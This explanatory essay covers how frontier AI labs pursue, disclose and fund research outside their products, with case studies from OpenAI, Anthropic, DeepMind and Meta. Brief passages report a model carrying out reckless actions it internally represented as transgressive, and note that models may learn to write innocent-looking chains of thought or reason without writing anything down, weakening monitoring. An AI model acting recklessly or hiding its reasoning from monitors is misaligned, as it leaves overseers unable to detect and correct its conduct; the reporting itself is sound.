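# Non-product research at AI labs: how it is pursued, disclosed and assessed from outside

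## What non-product research at an AI lab is

Non-product research is research that an AI company pursues without selling the result, even if it later leads to a product. The companies that matter most here are the frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the highest known level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They sell chatbots, coding tools and access to models. They also study how their models work inside, build models they never sell, and use new models for their own work before customers can.

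Outsiders can test a public chatbot by typing into it, but they see little of the work that a lab never sells. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, a commentary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Acharya and Delaney argue that systems well ahead of anything the public can use increasingly stay inside the labs, where policymakers and auditors cannot see the dangers they may pose.

### Models, compute and agents

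An AI model is a computer program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. It stores what it learns in its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts to improve the output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Customers of the frontier labs usually have no copy, so they send their requests to computers that the lab or a cloud company controls.

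Compute means computing power, and labs use it at two stages. Training compute goes into making the model, and researchers measure it in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Test-time compute goes into running the finished model each time someone gives it a task. For about a decade, most gains came from larger training runs, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. More recently, developers have also made considerable gains by letting models work longer on each question.

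Reasoning models put that idea into practice by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The survey illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. An ordinary model answers "sugar cube" and then justifies the answer line by line. A reasoning model checks a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settles on the coffee bean. The extra steps require more compute, so the same weights can give better or worse results depending on how much compute the user applies. A lab can use far more compute on a single problem than most customers would, so a striking result from inside a lab may be partly due to the extra compute as well as to a better model.

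A model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a web browser or memory, and add software that lets it plan and act over many steps with little supervision. Researchers compare models or agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A model's training data may have included the benchmark questions, and high scores often overstate how useful a system is in real work.

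### From experiment to public release

Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model from Anthropic, is a convenient example because the company documented it at length but declined to offer it to the public. Most of the details come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Labs use system cards to report a model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually at release.

Work on a new model starts with experiments. Staff try a different mix of data or a new training method on models small enough to train cheaply, then use what helps in the next large training run. Outsiders learn about this stage only if the lab publishes something or an employee talks. The collection of training data is partly visible from outside. Anthropic gathers some of its data from public websites with a crawler, ClaudeBot, and a website's operator can tell when the crawler has visited but can't see what Anthropic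 then does with the pages.

In the main training run, which labs call pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not yet behave like an assistant. During training the lab saves snapshots, or copies of the model at a given moment, so staff can examine it well before training ends. Early signs during Mythos Preview's training pointed to very strong general capabilities.

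Further training, or post-training, prepares the base model for use. Developers train it on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Around this stage, Anthropic hires crowd workers through data platforms to choose between outputs, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. The company also keeps versions that it never releases to the public, including a "helpful only" version without safeguards, which it used for some of its risk analyses. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the evaluation group Apollo Research, describes experiments with such versions as ordinary industry practice.

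Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, about six weeks before the system card appeared. This is internal deployment, the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it. Anthropic was worried enough about the model to hold a 24-hour review beforehand, for the first time, to gain assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Normally only employees have access at this stage, though Anthropic has recently loosened that a little. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders whose access resembles an employee's.

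Safety testing overlaps with internal use. Anthropic ran most of its reported tests on the final snapshot, with safeguards in place. It also gave the model to external groups, including government organisations, to look for risks in areas such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Anthropic published its account of the results in the system card on 7 April, so the wider public had to rely on what it chose to include.

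Those tests had shown that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave selected outside organisations, but not the public, access to the model. It had never before published a system card for a model without putting the model on general sale.

On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released a successor to the model it had held back less than three months earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a new model in two configurations that share the same weights, so Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) was slightly inaccurate in presenting the release as a public version of the earlier model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners and released Fable 5 to everyone, with filters that detect requests on subjects such as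 cybersecurity and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Someone who tests Fable 5 on hacking tasks will therefore get roughly the score of Opus 4.8 and learn very little about what Mythos 5 can do.

### Four kinds of unreleased work

Talk of "what the labs have internally" tends to run together several things that have little in common beyond being out of public reach.

Some research at AI labs is not meant to produce something a lab can sell. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an output, is a clear case because its results are knowledge about models. Anthropic's researchers examined the internals of Mythos 5 and found signs that the model represented certain reckless actions as transgressive while carrying them out. Anthropic reported the finding as part of its safety assessment. Interpretability can therefore bear on a product, and may influence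 whether a lab releases it.

An experimental model is one that a lab builds to try out methods. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that its experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and earned 35 points out of 42. Three former medallists had graded each proof independently. Only 67 of the 630 human contestants won gold, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad*. In a thread that the programmer Simon Willison copied to his weblog, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei called the system "an experimental research model" and said OpenAI did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. GPT-5, which went on sale in August, was a different model.

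OpenAI still had commercial plans for the experiment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post that appears on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, that the company would use techniques from the model in later ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model* reports that his colleague Jerry Tworek promised the public a much better version and noted that public releases now require a high level of polish. By 2026 unreleased models were producing new research mathematics.

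A finished model awaiting release is something a lab could sell but does not yet sell. GPT-4 was in this position for six months, during which OpenAI's staff could use it and the public could not, as Stix and colleagues note. More models may soon be in the same position. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei announced a separate measure the same day, which *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes as a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. Despite that headline, the next model is not awaiting release in the sense meant here, because Anthropic has not yet trained it.

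Mythos Preview was different again, because Anthropic gave customers access to it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and the company extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It set a price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one, and committed $100 million in credits towards the partners' use. A restricted release can thus be a sale. It is restricted because the lab decides who may buy and, in this case, lets them use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic has kept the arrangement for later models and, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, offers the current model to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists.

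Existing terms do not separate these cases very well. Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a set of recommendations for developers, uses "closed development" for any model that only staff and a few outside testers can reach. The term covers both the Olympiad model and the unreleased GPT-4, although OpenAI meant to sell only one of them. The guidance's category of "restricted API and hosted access" covers any model that people use through a controlled service without holding the weights, which includes both Mythos Preview and ordinary public chatbots.

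### Three kinds of secrecy

A lab can conceal that a model exists, what the model can do, or how it made the model. An outsider needs different evidence in each case.

Secrecy about a model's existence is the hardest kind to detect. Stix and colleagues cite a journalist's 2023 report in which an Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November. Anyone who judged the field in the summer of 2022 by publicly available chatbots would have underestimated it, with no obvious way to notice the mistake.

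In other cases a lab's models are known but have an undisclosed capability, which is an ability the lab has not made public. In late November 2026 rumours spread through the industry that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. When Nolan wrote about them, Anthropic had confirmed nothing and some experts thought the claims overblown. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on advances in cryptography that they had restricted access to their findings. Outsiders then knew that the findings existed, but not how far they went.

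A lab may say nothing about a capability because it has not noticed it. New capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and Stix and colleagues argue that developers may discover some of them only once their own staff start using the model. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a lab has missed a capability or chosen not to disclose it.

A lab can keep the details of how it made a model secret long after release. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is more than 300 pages long, and most of those pages cover how the model behaves in tests. Anthropic describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public information, other datasets and text from other models. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the number of parameters (the numbers set during training), the architecture, the training data and the methods were all undisclosed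 at release. OpenAI was similarly selective about its Olympiad model. It published the score immediately, and Altman explained that the system was a language model and not a specialised program for formal mathematics, but he did not name its new techniques.

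## Why labs fund research without a product, and what becomes of it

A company that pays for research risks handing the benefit to its rivals, who can often copy a result for less than it cost to find. Economists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mainly in industries such as chemicals, telephones and electronics. Their work helps explain why AI labs spend so heavily on research, and why much of that spending now goes to a few lines of work.

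### The economics of company research

In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), Richard Nelson argued that profit-seeking companies will do less basic research than would be good for society. Basic research aims to understand something, without a particular product in mind. Its results are often useful far from the field where they began, and the company that paid for them cannot collect from everyone who benefits. If a discovery costs $10 million and is worth $4 million to the company that makes it and $3 million to each of five rivals, the total benefit is $19 million. The research is worth doing, but the company would lose $6 million and probably won't do it. Nelson expected companies with many lines of business to do more basic research than others, because they are more likely to have a use for an unexpected result.

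In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow explained why a company cannot easily sell what it knows. A buyer has to hear an idea to judge it, and then no longer needs to pay for it. Research is also risky, and insuring a company against failure weakens its incentive to succeed.

The transformer is a clear example of research whose benefits a company could not keep to itself. Eight researchers at Google published this neural network design in June 2017, and nearly all large language models now use it. OpenAI built its first GPT model on it within about a year, and ChatGPT eventually became a competitor to Google's search engine. Google also benefited, since its own models use the transformer.

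A lab can also lose knowledge without publishing it, because competitors can train a model on the outputs of a better one, a technique called distillation. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it hid the model's chain of thought from users. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the main reason concerned safety and that a secondary reason was to prevent distillation. Anthropic has disclosed that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude (cited in Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

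Labs nevertheless have a reason to invest that Nelson's typical company lacked. A drug company that discovers something about plastics may have no use for it, but a lab that finds a better way to train a model can offer the improvement to programmers, lawyers and students at once, since they all use the same model. A lab with one main product can therefore be in much the same position as Nelson's company with many products.

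Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave another reason in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), where they argued that a company needs research of its own to recognise, understand and use good ideas from outside. On this account, using even published findings takes research, so a rival's discoveries can be a reason to do more of it. OpenAI's quick adoption of the transformer fits this argument well. Its researchers had already trained older kinds of network to predict text, so they knew what to do with a better one.

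In *Why Do Firms Do Basic Research (With Their Own Money)?* (1990), Nathan Rosenberg pointed to the profits from being first. Being first matters a good deal in AI, where a lead of a few months can win customers even if the method later leaks. Rosenberg also pointed to the contacts that a company's scientists make with scientists elsewhere, who are more willing to talk to people with something to offer in return. He argued, too, that basic findings often come out of practical work that nobody planned as basic research. In the 1960s, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson were trying to get rid of noise in a sensitive antenna at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, when they found radiation left over from the early universe.

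Despite these reasons to do science, many large companies have cut back on it. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018) studied large corporations between 1980 and 2006 and found that company scientists published less over time in a range of industries. They estimated that the value a company's research added had also dropped, while the value of its technical knowledge, as measured by patents, held steady. They thought changes in publication practices, such as greater secrecy, were unlikely to be the main cause, and found that science was still useful for making inventions. An earlier version of the paper linked the decline to globalisation and to companies narrowing their range of business. Arora and colleagues wrote that large firms seemed to value what science produces but not the science itself.

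Many companies came to rely on universities and start-ups for new ideas. In later work, Arora and colleagues argued that university knowledge is often in a form that companies cannot readily use, and that small firms could not fully replace corporate laboratories, which had combined several disciplines at the scale needed for hard technical problems. A 2019 Chinese-language essay in Caixin concluded that the large-scale hiring of machine-learning experts did not point to a revival of corporate research. It argued that companies might get quick results on easy problems, such as improving advertising auctions, but that managing long-term research inside a business would remain as hard as ever.

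That forecast looks too pessimistic about AI, because the frontier labs have rebuilt something like the old corporate laboratory, with many kinds of specialist sharing a very expensive set of machines. The forecast may still prove right about long-term work that doesn't improve the main product. In a later study, *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (2021), Arora, Belenzon and Lia Sheer traced citations from patents to about 800,000 corporate publications. They found that companies did more research when their own inventions drew on it, and less when their rivals' inventions did. A lab that followed this pattern would spend generously on methods for its next model, guard them closely, and spend much less on knowledge that helps everybody equally.

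### How much computing goes to research

Computing power is a frontier lab's largest cost, so how a lab divides it is better evidence of its priorities than a mission statement. The best-known breakdown, for OpenAI in 2024, comes from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the resources behind AI. Press reports put OpenAI's spending that year at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for running models for customers and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it counted the full $2 billion in 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes training from research, so Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

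It then estimated how much of the $5 billion went into final training runs, which directly produced the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, the biggest of them, it assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. A run near the middle of those ranges, with 60,000 chips for 125 days at $2, would cost $360 million. The final runs together cost about $500 million, a tenth of the spending on R&D compute and roughly 7% of the spending on all compute. The remaining $4.5 billion of R&D compute went to experiments of various sizes, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models.

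The figures came from documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection. OpenAI's audited accounts, which became public later, are broadly consistent with them. According to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on R&D in 2024, including costs other than computing, out of total costs of $12.48 billion. TechSpot reports that R&D spending rose to $19.18 billion in 2025, more than the company's revenue, and that $10.59 billion of it went to Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI with computing. Epoch AI had earlier projected that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025.

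Denain and Wu repeated the exercise for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their accounts when they joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final training runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend proportionally less on experiments, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. Only MiniMax fits that expectation, but three companies with wide error margins are weak evidence either way. Cohen and Levinthal's theory could explain Z.ai's result, since a follower may need to run many experiments of its own before it can use what the leaders have found.

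For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on press reports of the company's finances in 2025. It counted the $4.1 billion Anthropic reportedly spent on training as R&D compute, and calculated the cost of serving customers from a reported profit margin. The table shows these estimates alongside the others, with the R&D share calculated from the two middle columns.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Compute for customers | R&D share of the two |
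|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Anthropic's own figures became available in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Its compute bill for the first half of the year was $8.9 billion. Most of that went to R&D, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Revenue in the same six months was $16.3 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). That was nearly twice the whole compute bill, so revenue could cover the research computing, before Anthropic's other costs. R&D World puts the company's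 total R&D spending for the half-year at $9.74 billion, more than Merck, Eli Lilly or Pfizer spent. Spending on compute and infrastructure was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (Josh You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

Google DeepMind is harder to assess because its spending is hard to separate from Google's. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 to 2.5 million H100 chips, possibly a little less than OpenAI and much more than Anthropic. The wide range reflects uncertainty about how Google divides its machines among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other uses of AI.

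None of these companies publishes how much of its R&D spending goes to research not aimed at a product. Testing a training method for the next model and studying how neural networks represent grammar both count as R&D. The figures show that labs spend more on R&D than on serving customers, but a lab could drop all its exploratory projects without visibly changing the figures.

### What became of OpenAI's research lines

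OpenAI is the best case for tracing a research line, meaning a sustained programme of work on one question or method, because it began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with many lines and no product. Pachocki writes that around 2017 OpenAI saw results improve steadily with more computing power across several projects, including language, robotics and self-play in games. It then looked for far more computing power than it had originally planned to use, and increasingly concentrated on a few directions that could use it.

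Game playing was the most visible of the three. OpenAI Five, a system for the team game Dota 2, learned by playing against copies of itself (self-play) and adjusting its behaviour according to the results. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none, after playing the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota in ten months. OpenAI had expected such a long and complicated game to require new algorithms, but reported that it had mainly needed scale. It also announced that the match would be the system's last live event.

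The games project ended there, but its methods and people carried over to later work. OpenAI had trained the system with proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm it published in 2017. The algorithm changes a model's behaviour in small steps to keep one unlucky batch of experience from ruining what the model has learned. OpenAI later used it to train language models on human preferences, and that work led to ChatGPT. Pachocki led the research on OpenAI Five before he worked on GPT-4 and reasoning models.

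The robot hand project ended less well. OpenAI trained a control program for a human-like hand entirely in simulation, using the same training software as for Dota. Conditions in the simulation, such as the size of the object and the friction of the fingers, were varied throughout training so that the real world would be like one more variation. By October 2019 the hand could solve a Rubik's Cube. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and the neural network handled the much harder task of turning them. The hand succeeded in about 60% of attempts at moderately scrambled cubes, but only 20% for the hardest scrambles.

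OpenAI stopped its robotics research in October 2020 and confirmed this publicly the following July. It said that other approaches, including learning from human feedback, were producing faster progress. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the robotics team, discussed the decision in the podcast episode *What could make AI conscious?*. He still believed in the team's approach to robots but had come to think that making a model intelligent took far fewer resources with pretraining on existing data. A robot has to generate nearly all of its own data, whereas the internet already contained a vast amount of text. In early 2025, about four years after stopping, OpenAI was hiring for a new robotics team.

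The language project looked minor by comparison. In April 2017 OpenAI researchers described a network that they had trained for a month on four graphics chips to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable, although nobody had taught it to. Pachocki calls this work a precursor of the GPT models and, in retrospect, the most notable project. In 2017 it was not obvious that this line of research would be the one to pay for the other two. Nelson's point about unpredictable benefits applies inside a company as well as between companies.

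Reasoning models came from a later line of research. In mid-2023, a project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced Pachocki and his colleagues that they could scale up the training of such models. RL stands for reinforcement learning. In the form usually used for reasoning models, a model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check, and the training makes the reasoning behind successful attempts more likely. Over time the model learns habits such as trying another approach when the first fails. OpenAI started from a strong pretrained model, which the earlier work on games had lacked. Pachocki describes the advance as unlocking pretrained models' ability to form their own chains of thought.

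He and a colleague spent that night at the office, less excited about products than sobered by the thought that they would see machines smarter than themselves. He wrote this account three years later, after the project had succeeded, and has a stake in the story. The essay gives no scores from mid-2023 and does not describe the experiments, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the early evidence was.

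OpenAI kept those results to itself for more than a year before releasing the first product from this research, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. It reported that the full o1 model solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad team with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, its earlier general model. Scores rose with more reinforcement learning and with more test-time compute. The research led to OpenAI's main product, and by 2026 Pachocki was describing reasoning models as a rapidly growing part of the economy.

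The same line of research also produced knowledge about safety. OpenAI's researchers realised early on that they could look for signs of bad intentions in a model's chain of thought, provided that training never punished the model for what it wrote there. A model punished for its reasoning might learn to write more innocent-looking reasoning. This was the main reason for hiding the chain of thought in o1-preview, since users and reviewers who could see it would create pressure to make it more presentable. Pachocki now reports that the method is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models are better at reasoning about their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

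Other research continues alongside the products, such as OpenAI's work on sparse circuits, an approach to interpretability published in November 2025. In an ordinary language model, each part connects to thousands of others, which makes it hard to tell which connections matter for a given behaviour. The OpenAI team trained small models in which nearly all the connections had a weight of zero. It then removed everything that the model did not need for a simple task, such as closing a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit was small enough to follow by hand. One part detected the opening mark, another recorded whether it was single or double, and a third copied that information to the end of the text. At the same level of performance, these circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models. But the models would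 have no buyers, because they are expensive to train for what they can do. The team also could not yet scale them up far without making them harder to understand.

Evaluation, the design of tests for models, is closer to the business. In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations had drawn from their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared the models' work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the models in the first comparison, ahead of OpenAI's own. A test like this guides OpenAI's training and gives potential customers a reason to think that models can do their work. The results were also more believable because OpenAI published them even though a rival's model came first.

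OpenAI for Science, which the company set up in autumn 2025, works with researchers in universities and elsewhere. Its first large paper, published that November, collected cases in which scientists had used GPT-5. In one, an immunologist had spent months on an unexplained change in human immune cells. Given an unpublished chart, the model suggested a likely mechanism within minutes, and an experiment supported it. Because the paper selected cases that had gone well, it doesn't show how often the model helps. It also included new results in mathematics, and unreleased models would soon produce many more. Mathematics has nevertheless not been a priority. Pachocki says that OpenAI could probably make its models better at mathematical research if it concentrated on it, but that automating AI research and alignment research (how to get AI systems to act as people intend) seems more urgent. The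 mathematics is therefore largely a by-product of more general work, as Rosenberg would have expected.

### How other labs compare

Google DeepMind has sustained more separate lines of scientific research than OpenAI, and its parent company can afford them. The most notable is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. DeepMind entered the first version in an international prediction contest in 2018 and a much better one in 2020, when the organisers judged that it had largely solved the problem for single proteins. DeepMind published the method in 2021 and within a year had put more than 200 million predicted structures online for free. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

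AlphaFold did lead to a business, though one separate from Gemini, Google's family of general models. In 2021 Google's parent, Alphabet, set up Isomorphic Labs to design drugs with this kind of AI, and the company has since made agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis. Alphabet gave away the structures, which created enormous public value, and still kept the expertise to build the next version. Nelson's theory predicts that companies will do too little of this kind of work, and DeepMind is probably an exception for the reason he gave, which is that it belongs to a very large company with interests in many fields.

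DeepMind also applied its work on games to mathematics. Its AlphaProof system treats mathematics somewhat like a game in which each move is a step in a proof. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and learns from the ones that succeed. Its training method is based on that of AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. In July 2024 AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal, although they took up to three days on problems that contestants have hours to solve. OpenAI's experimental model, which reached the gold-medal standard a year later, wrote its proofs in ordinary language rather than Lean.

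AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, is useful to Google much more directly. A Gemini model proposes changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions go into the next round. In mathematics, it found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, the first improvement for that case in 56 years. It also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. For a company of Google's size, that saving could pay for a good deal of mathematical research. AlphaEvolve also sped up part of Gemini's own training.

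Anthropic has concentrated on interpretability since former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. Chris Olah, one of the founders, had led earlier interpretability work at OpenAI, so in this case the research moved with the people. In May 2024 his team published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which describes separating the activity inside Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of features, patterns that each correspond to something recognisable. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. When the researchers amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer and even described itself as the bridge. In March 2025 the team traced how features influence one another and found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a couplet, chose a rhyming word before composing the line that ended with it.

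Anthropic presents interpretability mainly as safety research, and has used it to study reckless behaviour in Mythos 5. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay of April 2025, its chief executive, Amodei, set 2027 as the target for interpretability that could reliably detect most problems in a model. He also wrote that Anthropic would try to turn the work into a business advantage, especially in industries where customers need explanations for decisions. A lab that can check its models better than its rivals can may also sell them to more cautious customers, so this research can serve both safety and profit, though that need not be true of all safety research.

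Among AI labs, Facebook AI Research (FAIR) is the closest parallel to the decline that Arora and colleagues measured. Meta founded it in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and promised its researchers the freedom to publish. FAIR developed PyTorch, the free software that much of the field, including OpenAI, uses to build its models, and its researchers produced the first Llama language model in 2023. From that year Meta shifted its emphasis to product groups, and it disbanded a FAIR team that worked on protein structure. In June 2025 it created Meta Superintelligence Labs and spent heavily on recruiting from competitors. That October it cut about 600 jobs from FAIR and other AI groups, but none from the new team responsible for its largest models. In November LeCun announced that he was leaving to start a company based on his own approach, which does not rely on scaling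 language models.

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy and announced that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe system far more intelligent than people. Investors have given it about $3 billion, and in April 2025 they valued it at $32 billion. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever argued that the gap between his company and larger ones was smaller than it seemed, because they used much of their computing to serve customers and much of their staff's time to work on products. Published figures only partly support him. Anthropic spent more on R&D compute in 2025 alone than Safe Superintelligence had raised in total, even excluding everything Anthropic spent on customers. Safe Superintelligence has released no papers, models or products, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has made any progress.

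### What the research is for, and whether it is narrowing

Most of these lines of research served more than one purpose. The early language work and RLSlow contributed to later products. AlphaFold produced scientific knowledge, a Nobel Prize and eventually a drug company. Chain-of-thought monitoring produced knowledge about safety and would not have existed without research on capabilities. A lab can rarely tell in advance which of these purposes its research will serve.

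Research without a product surely also helps labs recruit, though this benefit is harder to see in their accounts. Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) compared job offers to young biologists and found that employers who let scientists publish and pursue their own questions could offer lower wages. This discount may be smaller at AI labs because they pay extremely well, but a researcher with several lucrative offers may care even more about the work. Successful research also helps with investors. When OpenAI or DeepMind announces a mathematical result, it demonstrates a general ability that the company hopes to sell later, and the announcement costs much less than an advertising campaign with the same effect.

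Several senior researchers believe this kind of work is losing ground to products. OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-documented case. OpenAI formed the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get compute and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Fortune reported soon afterwards that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and never delivered the promised share.

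Jerry Tworek made a similar complaint when he left OpenAI in January 2026, saying he wanted to explore kinds of research that were hard to do there. He had helped develop the company's reasoning models and had promised the public a better version of the Olympiad model. The following month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was favouring ChatGPT over more experimental research, and that staff outside the main work on language models often failed to get the computing power they asked for. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected that account. He said foundational research still took most of the company's compute and investment, and included hundreds of projects that researchers had proposed themselves.

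Chen and his critics could both be right, because they may mean different things by research. The published accounts largely support Chen on total spending. OpenAI's R&D spending rose about two and a half times between 2024 and 2025 and remained far larger than its cost of revenue, which covers running models for customers. Cost of revenue grew slightly faster, from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion, or about 2.8 times. The critics are mostly concerned about variety, fearing that a growing budget goes to variations on one idea. No lab has published figures that would show whether it does.

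Pachocki essentially concedes that OpenAI's research has become narrower and defends the choice. He thinks most new algorithms are discovered in the course of scaling, since researchers with more compute also tend to find better methods. On that view, a lab that divided its machines among twenty unrelated ideas would fall behind on all of them. OpenAI now focuses on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of developing their successors. Pachocki also defends this focus as the only way to stay at the frontier, though he doubts that speeding up AI research is the right choice for the field as a whole. OpenAI's researchers already run more experiments per person than ever, according to Fortune (2026), with agents doing much of the routine work.

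Anthropic makes a similar bet. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the labs closely, concludes from the company's share prospectus that its core business plan is this same loop, in which AI improves AI. By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. If two competing labs each believe that they would fall behind by pursuing other ideas, neither has much reason to fund an approach that looks promising but might take ten years. If scaling continues to work, the labs will have lost little of commercial value by neglecting other ideas. If progress slows, they may have to turn to approaches that people like LeCun and Sutskever left to pursue, and will then need enough in-house expertise to recognise a good one.

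## What labs publish, what they withhold and why

Labs that guard their methods still publish a great deal, from journal articles to remarks on social media. The form a lab chooses strongly affects how much outsiders learn and whether anyone independent has checked it.

### The channels of disclosure

Research papers usually contain the most detail. Specialists can judge the method, and if a lab submits its paper to a journal, independent reviewers can ask for more. Nature published the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1 in September 2025 after such a review. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek added technical details and addressed the suspicion that R1 had learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models. It also disclosed that turning its base model into R1 had cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. Most lab papers are not reviewed this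 way, because the labs just post them online. Labs seldom describe their training data in full and rarely write up failed experiments.

Journals sometimes accept less than full disclosure. In May 2024 Nature published Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3, a successor to its protein-structure program, without the code. Other scientists could use the program only through a website that limited daily predictions. Many protested, and DeepMind released the code that November for non-commercial use. Its sister company Isomorphic Labs was using the same technology to design drugs, which gave Alphabet a commercial reason to withhold the code.

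A post on a company's own website reaches more people and needs no reviewer's approval. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works against a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic said neither attack affected any system then in use.

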